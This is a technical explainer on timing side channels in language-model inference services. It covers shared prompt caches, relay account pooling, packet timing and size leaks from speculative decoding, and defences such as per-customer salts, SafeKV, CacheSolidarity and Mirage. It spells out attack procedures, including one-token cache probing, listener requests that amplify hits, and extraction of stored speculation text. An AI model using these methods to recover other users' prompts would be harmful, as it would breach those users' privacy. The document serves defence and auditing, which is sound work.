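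In 2024, the audit detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's own organisation, as both companies' documentation said. After the team reported the results, at least five providers made changes, and OpenAI stopped the sharing on its embedding model.

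A provider may have a cache even if a timing test doesn't detect one. The test found no timing difference for DeepSeek, although the cached-token counts in DeepSeek's responses confirmed that there had been cache hits. DeepSeek says each user has a separate cache, and the counts were consistent with this.

The audit also shows that detecting a shared cache is much easier than reading prompts from it. Hundreds of measurements can prove that sharing occurs even when a single response is ambiguous. The team tried to extract prompts one token at a time but couldn't reliably detect whether one more token was cached. They argue that an earlier version of Song and colleagues' attack avoided this problem because it ran locally, without network delays, and used knowledge of the likely prompts.

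A public catalogue of software flaws lists the same leak in vLLM as CVE-2025-46570 and rates it as low severity. The entry covers versions before 0.9.0, in which the first token arrived measurably faster when a prompt's opening matched one already in the cache. The fix lets operators separate customers' caches, but they have to turn on the separation. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) found the leak in version 0.26.0, where a cached request took 22% as long as an uncached one. The paper explains that vLLM, SGLang and a related program, LMCache, identify stored text only by its tokens, without recording which customer sent it.

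Giving each customer a separate cache may not protect people who reach the provider through a relay, a company that forwards many customers' requests to model providers. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that relays often send different customers' requests through the same provider account. The provider then treats those customers as one and lets them share a cache. None of the five relay programs that the team ran gave each customer a separate provider account by default.

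Sun and colleagues used the cached token counts reported in the responses, so they didn't need to time anything. In their basic test, Alice sends a new text, Bob sends the same text through a different relay account, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated text. If the cached token counts are 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0, Bob has read an entry that Alice created. Alice's repeat confirms that the cache was working, and Bob's unrelated text confirms that the responses don't report hits for every text.

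The team looked at 28 heavily used models on the relay service OpenRouter and found sharing between accounts on at least one route for 12 of them. One model showed no sharing on the route tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and the team didn't test the other four. On one production route, they recovered eight consecutive words of a text they had planted, though each word was one of only four possibilities. The same sharing could occur in an application that sends all its users' prompts through one provider account.

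### Conversations on the network

Encryption hides the text of a response, but anyone who can watch the network connection can still see when each packet arrives and how large it is. With speculative decoding, the timing of the packets depends on how predictable the response is. An internet provider or someone with access to a router along the connection could record it without sending the service any requests at the time.

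*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) first checked whether commercial models had this weakness. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took as long to count to 100 as to write a difficult program of the same length. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on the easy tasks. This suggested that OpenAI had added a method that generates predictable text faster, though the timings didn't show which one.

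They then trained a classifier on the gaps between packets. On open-source systems, it correctly distinguished conversations about medical advice from ones about programming 89.5–99.8% of the time after several rounds. On ChatGPT's website, where the classifier also used packet sizes, it identified the topic from a single response 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o. It picked the right language out of ten almost half the time. All these tests used a short list of possible topics or languages, and identifying the subject of an arbitrary conversation would be much harder.

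Timing alone distinguished two known prompts to Claude 3 Opus with only 60% accuracy, because the service sometimes put several tokens into one packet. Using packet sizes to estimate how many tokens each packet contained raised the accuracy to 100%.

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, relied mainly on packet sizes. When the main model accepts several guessed tokens, the service sends them together in a larger packet. The team recorded the pattern of sizes for 50 medical questions and trained a classifier to recognise which question somebody had asked. They tested four kinds of speculative decoding, with the model's answers varying either a little or a lot between runs:

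| Speculation method | Accuracy with little variation | Accuracy with more variation |
|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE, on a remote vLLM server | 77.6% | 24.0% |

The first three methods were all more than 90% accurate, compared with 2% for random guessing, but only because the attacker had recorded the exact questions in advance. When users asked the same things in different words, accuracy fell to at most 40%. That could still expose a patient's illness, especially if the attacker can combine several responses.

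Other properties of a response leak information even without speculative decoding. *Time Will Tell* (2024) uses timing to estimate the number of tokens in an answer. An operator can't switch this leak off as they could a cache. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes an attack by Weiss and others on services that sent each token in its own packet. The packet sizes revealed the length of every token, which was enough to reconstruct 29% of responses and infer the topic of 55%.

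### Text stored for speculation

REST, the method with the highest accuracy in the table, predicts the next tokens by looking up similar passages in a collection of stored text. This creates a second leak, which any customer could exploit. If several tokens arrive together, the service must have predicted them correctly, so the collection must contain that sequence.

Wei and colleagues filled the collection with 120,000 public chatbot conversations and prompted the model to write text likely to match them. Asking for random paragraphs exposed about 70,000 different sequences in three hours. Asking it to continue leaked sequences exposed about 200,000, at more than 25 tokens a second.

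This theft differs from training data extraction because the model may never have trained on the stored text. The model writes the leaked words itself, and the attacker uses timing or packet size only to confirm that they are also in the collection. The leak would matter most if an operator had built the collection from private documents or customers' conversations.

### How noise and load hinder the attacker

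Ordinary variation in response times hinders the attacker as well as the operator. Suppose a cache hit saves Δ milliseconds on average and single measurements have a standard deviation of σ. To distinguish hits from misses by comparing averages, the attacker needs about this many measurements in each group:

n = 2 × (σ / Δ)² × (1.645 + 1.282)²

A value of 1.645 sets the false positive rate at 5%, and 1.282 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With a difference of 50 milliseconds and noise of 200 milliseconds, n is 2 × 16 × 8.57, or about 274. Doubling the noise would raise n to about 1,100.

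If each cached token saves 0.1 milliseconds, a saving of 50 milliseconds corresponds to 500 cached tokens. Detecting a single cached token through the same noise would take almost 70 million measurements per group. This helps explain why extracting prompts one token at a time worked on low-noise test systems but not in Gu and colleagues' trials on commercial services. PromptPeek avoids much of the problem because an extra matching token changes the order of the replies, however little time it saves.

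Abu Bakar measured the effect of load on a vLLM server that real users were also using. The study added programs that sent a steady stream of other requests, and calculated the ratio Δ/σ at each level. The formula turns these ratios into measurement counts:

| Added load | Δ/σ | Measurements needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| none, ordinary users only | 0.78 | about 28 |
| two programs | 0.21 | about 385 |
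| four programs | 0.14 | about 875 |
| eight programs | 0.08 | about 2,500 |

The first two programs made the attack far harder. The differences between the last three rows could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that adding more load helps further. In another experiment, a random uncached request took longer than a random cached one 65% of the time with no added load. This fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when other requests overlapped with about 61% of the measurement time, but was 57% when they overlapped with nearly all of it. Intermittent load may interfere more than constant load because it can slow one measurement in a pair and not the other.

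The large drop under load also occurred on a vLLM server with two processors. Two small tests with SGLang were inconclusive. Abu Bakar warns against relying on load for protection, since an attacker can wait until the server is less busy.

Load from other users can also remove the evidence by pushing the target text out of the cache. PromptPeek recovered shorter texts once there were more than about 200 simulated users, because their requests filled the memory. Each simulated user sent 40 requests every three hours, so 200 of them sent less than one request a second. The test ran on a single processor, and a service with more cache memory would keep the target for longer.

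Heavy load weakens attacks on speculative decoding much more when they use packet timing than when they use packet sizes. Wei and colleagues identified questions on the remote server from the gaps between packets with 14.4% accuracy, which fell to 6.4% under simulated heavy load. They report that accuracy using packet sizes stayed at 77.6%. But they had grouped packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other, so severe congestion on a real network might make those groups harder to separate and reduce this accuracy.

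A recorded timing pattern can also go out of date. Carlini and Nasr trained their attack once and repeated it over a month. It kept working on two Claude models, gradually became less accurate on GPT-4 Turbo, and suddenly became no better than guessing on GPT-3.5. A software or hardware change can have this effect even if nobody intended it to stop an attack.

### Why probing a cache limits repetition

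Averaging many measurements works only if the attacker can repeat them under the same conditions, which a cache usually prevents. To find out whether a text is cached, the attacker has to send it, and the service then stores it, so a second attempt will be fast whether or not anyone else ever sent the text.

Gu and colleagues could collect 250 clean measurements because they controlled both accounts and used a new random prompt each time. A real attacker cares about one particular text and gets only one clean measurement for each guess. If hits and misses were equally likely and differed by 50 milliseconds, with normally distributed noise that had a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, an attacker with a single measurement would be right at most about 55% of the time.

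Song and colleagues cleared the cache between trials by sending batches of unrelated requests. This removes the attacker's copy but can also remove the victim's, in which case the victim has to send the text again before the next trial. An application's system prompt is a practical target because it is sent with every request, unlike a private message sent once.

Sun and colleagues dealt with the problem by repeating each guess after a second opening that the victim had never used. Any difference between the cached token counts for the two openings must then come from the victim. This worked because the counts were exact. With noisy response times, the attacker would again need many repetitions to detect such a small difference.

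### What cache probing leaves in the logs

Extracting a prompt from a shared cache takes many requests, and they look unusual as a group. An operator who logs token counts and compares prompts should see several of these signs:

- Many requests ask for a single token of output, because the attacker needs only the time of the first token.
- Long runs of prompts are identical except for the last token or block. Once a guess succeeds, the next run starts with the longer text.
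- The same account sends bursts of identical filler requests, or long unrelated prompts that fill the cache.
- An account gets a cache hit on a long text that it has never sent before.

In the PromptPeek tests, recovering a whole prompt took an average of about 1,500 to 4,800 guesses, depending on the type of prompt, plus the filler requests. The attacker could spread these requests over several accounts.

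Some ordinary programs leave similar traces. A customer who sorts emails into categories may use one template and request one token each time, but each prompt contains a different email. A code editor that suggests the next few words sends a prompt that keeps growing as the programmer types, but it rarely tries hundreds of alternatives at the same position, as a cache probe does. The attack that recovers a model's last layer also requests single tokens, but it changes the request settings, not the text.

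A cache hit on text that an account has not sent before is the most direct sign of a timing attack, but it is often harmless. Sun and colleagues examined 17 openings that popular coding tools add to their users' prompts, and each contained at least 1,559 tokens that never changed. On a service with a shared cache, every new user of such a tool would get a hit on their first request. To tell attacks from ordinary use, the operator would have to record which account created each cache entry, then look for hits on text that only one other customer uses.

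If the requests come through a relay, the provider may see the attacker and the victim as the same account. Only the relay's own log can then show that one customer's request matched cached text from another customer.

An attacker who only wants to know whether someone has used a particular document needs just one request if the response reports cached tokens. If the document isn't in the cache, that request looks the same in the log as a genuine one.

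Cache probing is also unlikely to cause a noticeable general slowdown. Each guess produces one token, and most of its prompt is already in the cache, so it takes little computation. Clearing the cache is the exception, because it also evicts other customers' entries. A surge of new customers could also evict those entries, so the operator would still have to check which accounts sent the requests that filled the cache.

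An attacker who only watches the network leaves no trace in the service's log during the attack. They have to record examples beforehand, but for the 50 medical questions this took at most 1,500 requests, which they could send weeks earlier from an unrelated account.

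## Closing the timing leak

Some timing attacks leave little or no trace in the logs, so the operator has to remove the timing differences or disguise them. Most published defences concern the prefix cache and are designed to keep as much of its speed as possible. The bluntest one ends all cache sharing between customers.

### Separate caches for each customer

vLLM looks up each block of cached text by a key. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, explain that the key depends on the block's tokens and on the key of the block before it. An operator can add a salt, a value specific to one customer, to the first key. This changes all the later keys too, so two customers who send the same text never match each other's entries. Each customer still gets faster answers when repeating their own prompts.

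Separate caches or salts give nearly complete protection. Yan and Zhang ran three cache attacks on three models. On an unprotected service, the most successful attack based on first-token times recovered 92.4% of its targets. With either defense, no attack recovered more than 1%.

Separate caches delay responses more when customers' prompts overlap more. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured reuse rates between users of 9% to 63% in three public collections of prompts. Gu and colleagues had expected the delay to be small because different users rarely send prompts with long matching openings. The table shows how much longer customers waited for the first token with separate caches than with a shared one. Chu and colleagues measured the first four rows, and Yan and Zhang the last two.

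| Model and traffic | Extra wait |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, users with overlapping prompts | 2–9% |
| Llama-2-70B, users with overlapping prompts | 8–39% |
| Qwen3-235B, long conversations | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1, long conversations | 118% |
| Llama-3-8B, 64 customers with the same opening, 8 requests a second | 2% |
| The same customers, 16 requests a second | 243% |

In the last two rows, the server had to process the same opening again for each customer. It kept up at 8 requests a second, but at 16 the extra work created a queue. In another test by Yan and Zhang, a server with a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as much traffic as one with separate caches. On such traffic, an operator who separated the caches would need about 60% more processors.

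### Sharing only harmless text

Chu and colleagues built SafeKV, which shares cached text between customers only after checking it for private information. Every new cache entry starts as private. Simple rules detect patterns such as phone numbers, a small language model checks what the rules can't classify, and the main model handles the hardest cases. The checks run in the background, so customers don't wait for them.

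The attacker failed to tell hits from misses on sensitive text in more than 94% of test periods on average. SafeKV also recovered much of the lost speed, cutting the extra wait from 50% to 12% on Qwen3-235B and from 118% to 34% on DeepSeek-R1.

If the checks wrongly approve a private text, a second safeguard can make it private again. The safeguard divides the number of customers who used an entry by the number of hits. An attacker who repeatedly probes one entry lowers this ratio until the system stops sharing the entry. But an attacker who used a new account for each probe would keep the ratio high, so the safeguard might never trigger.

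Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (*CacheSolidarity*, 2026) wrote their own version of SafeKV because its code wasn't public. Their version missed private information in about 3% of prompts, including the sentence "I work in the only bakery in the city". Its small model also took 2.6 seconds per check when it shared a processor with the main model, compared with about 0.12 seconds in Chu and colleagues' tests. Slow checks don't delay answers, but the cache may discard an entry before other customers are allowed to use it.

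Even text with no private information can reveal something if an attacker learns who used it. In one of Sun and Xiao's tests, an application looked up excerpts from Wikipedia to answer a user's question. An attacker who knew when the user asked could tell 85–97% of the time which of four excerpts the application had retrieved.

### Isolating text that several customers have used

Pennas and colleagues' system, CacheSolidarity, records which customer created each cache entry and restricts sharing once a second customer uses it. It does this without reading the prompts.

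Suppose Ana's prompt contains a company's standard instructions followed by her name. Ben sends the same instructions with his own name. The system reuses the cached instructions and marks the point where his prompt stops matching Ana's. If an attacker then sends the instructions followed by "Ana", reuse stops at the mark, so the correct guess takes as long as a wrong one. Ana and Ben can still reuse their own text past the mark.

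This takes 0.007 milliseconds per request. On average, performance stayed within 5–10% of that of a fully shared cache, and first tokens arrived up to 30% sooner than with separate caches. CacheSolidarity protected about 96% of the prompts that contained private information, nearly the same share as SafeKV.

The defense can't protect a secret in the first cache entry, because there is no earlier entry to mark. It also can't stop an attacker who guesses correctly before anyone else has shared the text. Pennas and colleagues estimate that a first guess would succeed for about 3% of prompts, but that assumes the attacker has to guess the private words. Someone who already has a confidential document and wants to know whether a company is using it would succeed on the first try. Pennas and colleagues recommend separate caches where security has to be absolute.

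### Delaying responses during an attack

Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, keeps the shared cache and delays responses only when somebody seems to be guessing. It counts how many different continuations a user tries after a sensitive opening. The first gets a normal response, but a second soon afterwards triggers the delay, which lasts until the count decays, after about 138 seconds without further guesses.

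Mirage then holds the first token until a target time, set slightly above the 97th percentile of recent cache misses:

added delay = max(0, target time − actual time)

In one test, Mirage delayed a cache hit from about 150 milliseconds to 418. It delays all the later tokens by the same amount, because delaying only the first would make the rest arrive in a burst. When several guesses arrive together, it also releases the answers in random order, which blocks attacks like PromptPeek.

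The three attacks recovered at most 0.4% of their targets. First-token times for public prompts stayed within 1.5% of those on an unprotected service. A single request with a sensitive opening took 150 milliseconds, but would have taken 417 milliseconds if every sensitive request had been delayed.

Yan and Zhang call the defence provable, but the proof depends on conditions that an operator has to check. Mirage must recognise the opening as sensitive and count all the guesses against it. The gaps between later tokens must reveal nothing more than the first-token time does. After the delay, first-token times for hits and misses must have almost the same distribution. Yan and Zhang estimated the remaining difference at about 0.06 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation), though a better classifier might find a larger difference.

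The way Mirage counts guesses also involves a compromise. When all users shared one count, it delayed 93% of harmless requests that followed a popular opening, slowing them from 25 to 87 milliseconds. In a simulation, counting each authenticated user's guesses separately eliminated these delays. But an attacker with many authenticated accounts would then apparently get one undelayed guess from each.

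### Delaying every response

A simpler approach is to delay every cache hit until it looks like a miss. Gu and colleagues point out that the provider would still save processing time, although customers would no longer get faster answers.

The delay has to match the slowest misses rather than typical ones. Yan and Zhang tried delays that imitated the usual spread of miss times. This added only 10 milliseconds on average, but a classifier shown one hit and one miss could still tell them apart 67% of the time. Delaying to the 97th percentile of miss times added 35 milliseconds and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 53%, close to guessing.

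Random delays seem more attractive because they can be shorter on average, and attackers can rarely repeat a measurement to average out the noise. But this protection fails if a single guess also changes the timing of other requests.

### Padding and merging packets

Even with these cache defences, an observer on the network can learn about a conversation through speculative decoding. To prevent that, the service has to hide how many tokens the main model accepted in each step.

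Padding every packet to the same size hides the number of tokens in it. But if the service still sends a packet after every step, an observer can see how many steps there were and how long each one took. The service can hide this too by collecting the text and sending it at fixed intervals.

For example, it could send one 1,000-byte packet every half second. A 5.4-second answer would take 11 packets, or only about 11 kilobytes. The main drawback is that each token waits a quarter of a second on average and the text appears in chunks. The observer can still see roughly how long the whole answer took, which partly depends on how predictable the text was.

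Padding is useless when the attacker is a customer trying to find out what text the service has stored for speculative decoding, because customers can decrypt their own packets and count the tokens. Merging packets makes the count less informative, but keeping private text out of the store is safer.

### Where the saved time goes

When a service delays its response to a cache hit, the processor still finishes the work early and can start on the next request sooner. Sun and Xiao show that an attacker can detect the hit from the timing of the requests behind it.

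Serving programs process a limited number of tokens in each step, and the limit was 2,048 for vLLM on the team's hardware. By default, these programs admit requests in order of arrival and never pause while work is waiting. When one request skipped 1,024 cached tokens, each of the 16 requests behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

An attacker can magnify even a tiny saving. Suppose a guess has 48 tokens, of which 16 are in the cache if the victim has sent them. The attacker follows it with "listeners", requests containing unrelated text that ask for one token of output. The first listener has 2,016 tokens and the others have 2,048 each:

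- If the guess is right, its 32 remaining tokens and the first listener exactly fill one step. Each later listener fills one step of its own.
- If the guess is wrong, all 48 tokens need processing. The last 16 tokens of the first listener spill over into the next step, which pushes 16 tokens of the next listener into the step after that, and so on. Every listener finishes one step later.

In a test with a 16-token hit and eight listeners, the timings of seven listeners shifted by 156 to 162 milliseconds, while the guess's own response time barely changed.

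Sun and Xiao measure success by the attacker's advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of answering "cached" when it isn't. The advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. They replayed real traffic on one vLLM server at up to half its capacity, with listeners before and after each guess. For texts of 256 tokens or more, the advantage was at least 0.98. Each guess took a short burst of 20 to 176 requests.

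The attack has practical limits. At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, partly because the cache had sometimes discarded the victim's text. When four servers took requests in turn, a single guess at a 1,024-token text gave an advantage of at most 0.11, because it usually reached the wrong server. Even rare false alarms matter if the attacker tests many texts. If only one in 1,000 is in the cache, as few as 14% of positive answers may be right, given the measured error rates. Sun and Xiao didn't test any commercial service.

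#### The general limit

Sun and Xiao also prove a limit that doesn't depend on this particular attack. The attacker is an ordinary customer and sees only what any customer sees. If no customer can detect that somebody else's text is in the cache, no customer can be getting faster answers because of it, since the faster answers would reveal it. If the service allows a small leak, the average benefit to a customer from a given text is at most

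k × ε × R

where k is the number of other accounts that sent the text, ε is the largest advantage the service allows an attacker, and R is the range of possible response times. With ten other accounts and response times between 0 and 2 seconds, an advantage of 0.01 allows an average saving of at most 0.2 seconds. Reducing the advantage to 0.001 limits the saving to 20 milliseconds.

The proof makes several assumptions:

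- The attacker and the customer who benefits both stay within the provider's rate limits. Sun and Xiao leave open whether customers above those limits could keep the savings safely.
- The customers who share text don't reveal it through their own behaviour. For instance, the lengths of their answers are fixed, and the timing of their later requests doesn't depend on what the answers say.
- The time a step takes depends on the number and length of the requests, not on their content. This excludes mixture-of-experts models from the proof, although the attack also worked on one.
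- The leak must stay within the limit for every pattern of traffic, including an idle server. A design that leaks only when the server is quiet still fails this test.

A provider could keep the savings for itself by releasing every response exactly when it would have been ready without sharing between customers. The processor would sit idle for the saved time, which might reduce the electricity bill. But the provider would have to predict how long the skipped work would have taken and allow a margin for error. Sun and Xiao estimate that under constant heavy load, these margins would use up the time saved by one 1,024-token cache hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

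#### Whether the other designs escape it

If each customer has a separate cache, an attacker can't detect hits on other customers' text, but the operator loses all the savings from sharing. The other designs keep some of those savings and so still leak some information. With SafeKV, for example, an attacker can still find out whether someone has used a particular text if the system classifies that text as harmless.

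Sun and Xiao tested CacheSolidarity directly and detected the first hit between customers with an advantage of about 0.98. The marks it adds also leaked information, because they change how much of a later prompt the cache supplies, which reveals where an earlier customer's prompt stopped matching. CacheSolidarity can also switch itself off when a busy service makes first-token times for hits and misses hard to tell apart. That looks risky, because the listeners detected 1,024-token hits at half capacity, when the first-token time of the guess itself revealed very little.

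Sun and Xiao didn't test Mirage, but its design appears to have the same weakness. It delays only suspicious requests while the processor moves on to others at full speed, so listeners with harmless text would escape the delay. A single guess also wouldn't trigger it. Yan and Zhang designed Mirage to stop attackers from reconstructing unknown text through many guesses, and their results still support that use.

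Random delays work poorly because one guess changes the timing of many listeners, and the attacker can average over them. *Governing the KV Cache* proposed random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. On an idle server, this left the attacker an advantage of about 0.99 for texts of 1,024 tokens or more. To reduce the advantage to 0.1, the service would have to add an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to every response, depending on the text's length and how the attacker arranged the listeners.

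### What providers and vLLM changed

Large providers mostly keep a separate cache for each organisation or account rather than for each user. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI still separates caches by organisation and warns customers that timing can be observed. Anthropic recently went from sharing caches across an organisation to sharing them only within a workspace, a subdivision of the organisation's account. Azure separates caches by subscription, and Amazon Bedrock separates them by account. The model host Fireworks gives timing attacks as its reason for separating customers' caches, according to documentation that Sun and Xiao consulted in October 2026.

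These boundaries may be too wide for some customers. Gu and colleagues suggest that a company create separate organisations for employees who shouldn't see each other's information. An application that serves many people through one account has to separate those users itself. Sun and Xiao recommend that providers accept a key for each group that needs its own cache.

vLLM's own fix was the salt, which operators still have to turn on. A personal blog post, *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (2026), says that vLLM, SGLang and several other programs still share cached text between customers by default. Its author tested vLLM 0.19.1 without a salt, sending five possible system prompts once each. The correct one took 76 milliseconds and the others took 133 to 136. The author blames the slow adoption of salts on the speed that providers would lose.

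Anyone who runs vLLM for several customers should therefore set the salt explicitly. The operator's gateway should calculate it from the customer's authenticated identity and a secret key. If customers could choose their own salts, an attacker might be able to copy a victim's. The operator can check the setting by running the two-account caching test described earlier against its own service.

### Logging times before the delay

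If a service delays responses, the times that customers see no longer show how quickly it is working. With Mirage's method, the customer waits for the actual time or the target time, whichever is longer. If the target is 418 milliseconds and a hardware fault doubles the actual time from 150 to 300 milliseconds, the customer still waits 418 milliseconds, so monitoring that records only client-side times misses the fault. Mirage updates its target from recent cache misses, so client-side times may rise later, but not by the same amount as the original slowdown.

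The opposite mistake is also possible, because an alarm based on client-side times would detect the defence itself. When Mirage starts delaying an account's responses, those times jump from 150 to 418 milliseconds, although the service is no slower.

The operator should therefore record when each token leaves the model, before adding any delay. Mirage already takes this timestamp because it needs the actual time to calculate the delay. If the operator also logs the added delay and the release time, it can check both the service and the defence. It should calculate residual latency from the pre-delay timestamps and time canary requests at the same point. It can then use the canary sent through the public address to confirm that customers see the intended delay. Turning on separate caches also changes normal response times, so the operator needs to refit the latency model afterwards.

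These internal times must stay inside the company. Gu and colleagues could read server-side timings from more than half of the services they audited, often in undocumented fields of the response. If a service delays its answers but reports the original processing time in such a field, it reveals what the delay was meant to hide. Cached token counts and billing discounts can reveal it too.

Random delays are a particular problem for customers and outside auditors who can measure response times only from the client side. In the earlier example, detecting a 50-millisecond difference took about 274 measurements in each group. If the service adds random delays with a standard deviation of one second, an auditor looking for a slowdown of that size needs about 7,100 measurements before the change and another 7,100 after it. In practice, the auditor would need access to the operator's internal logs.
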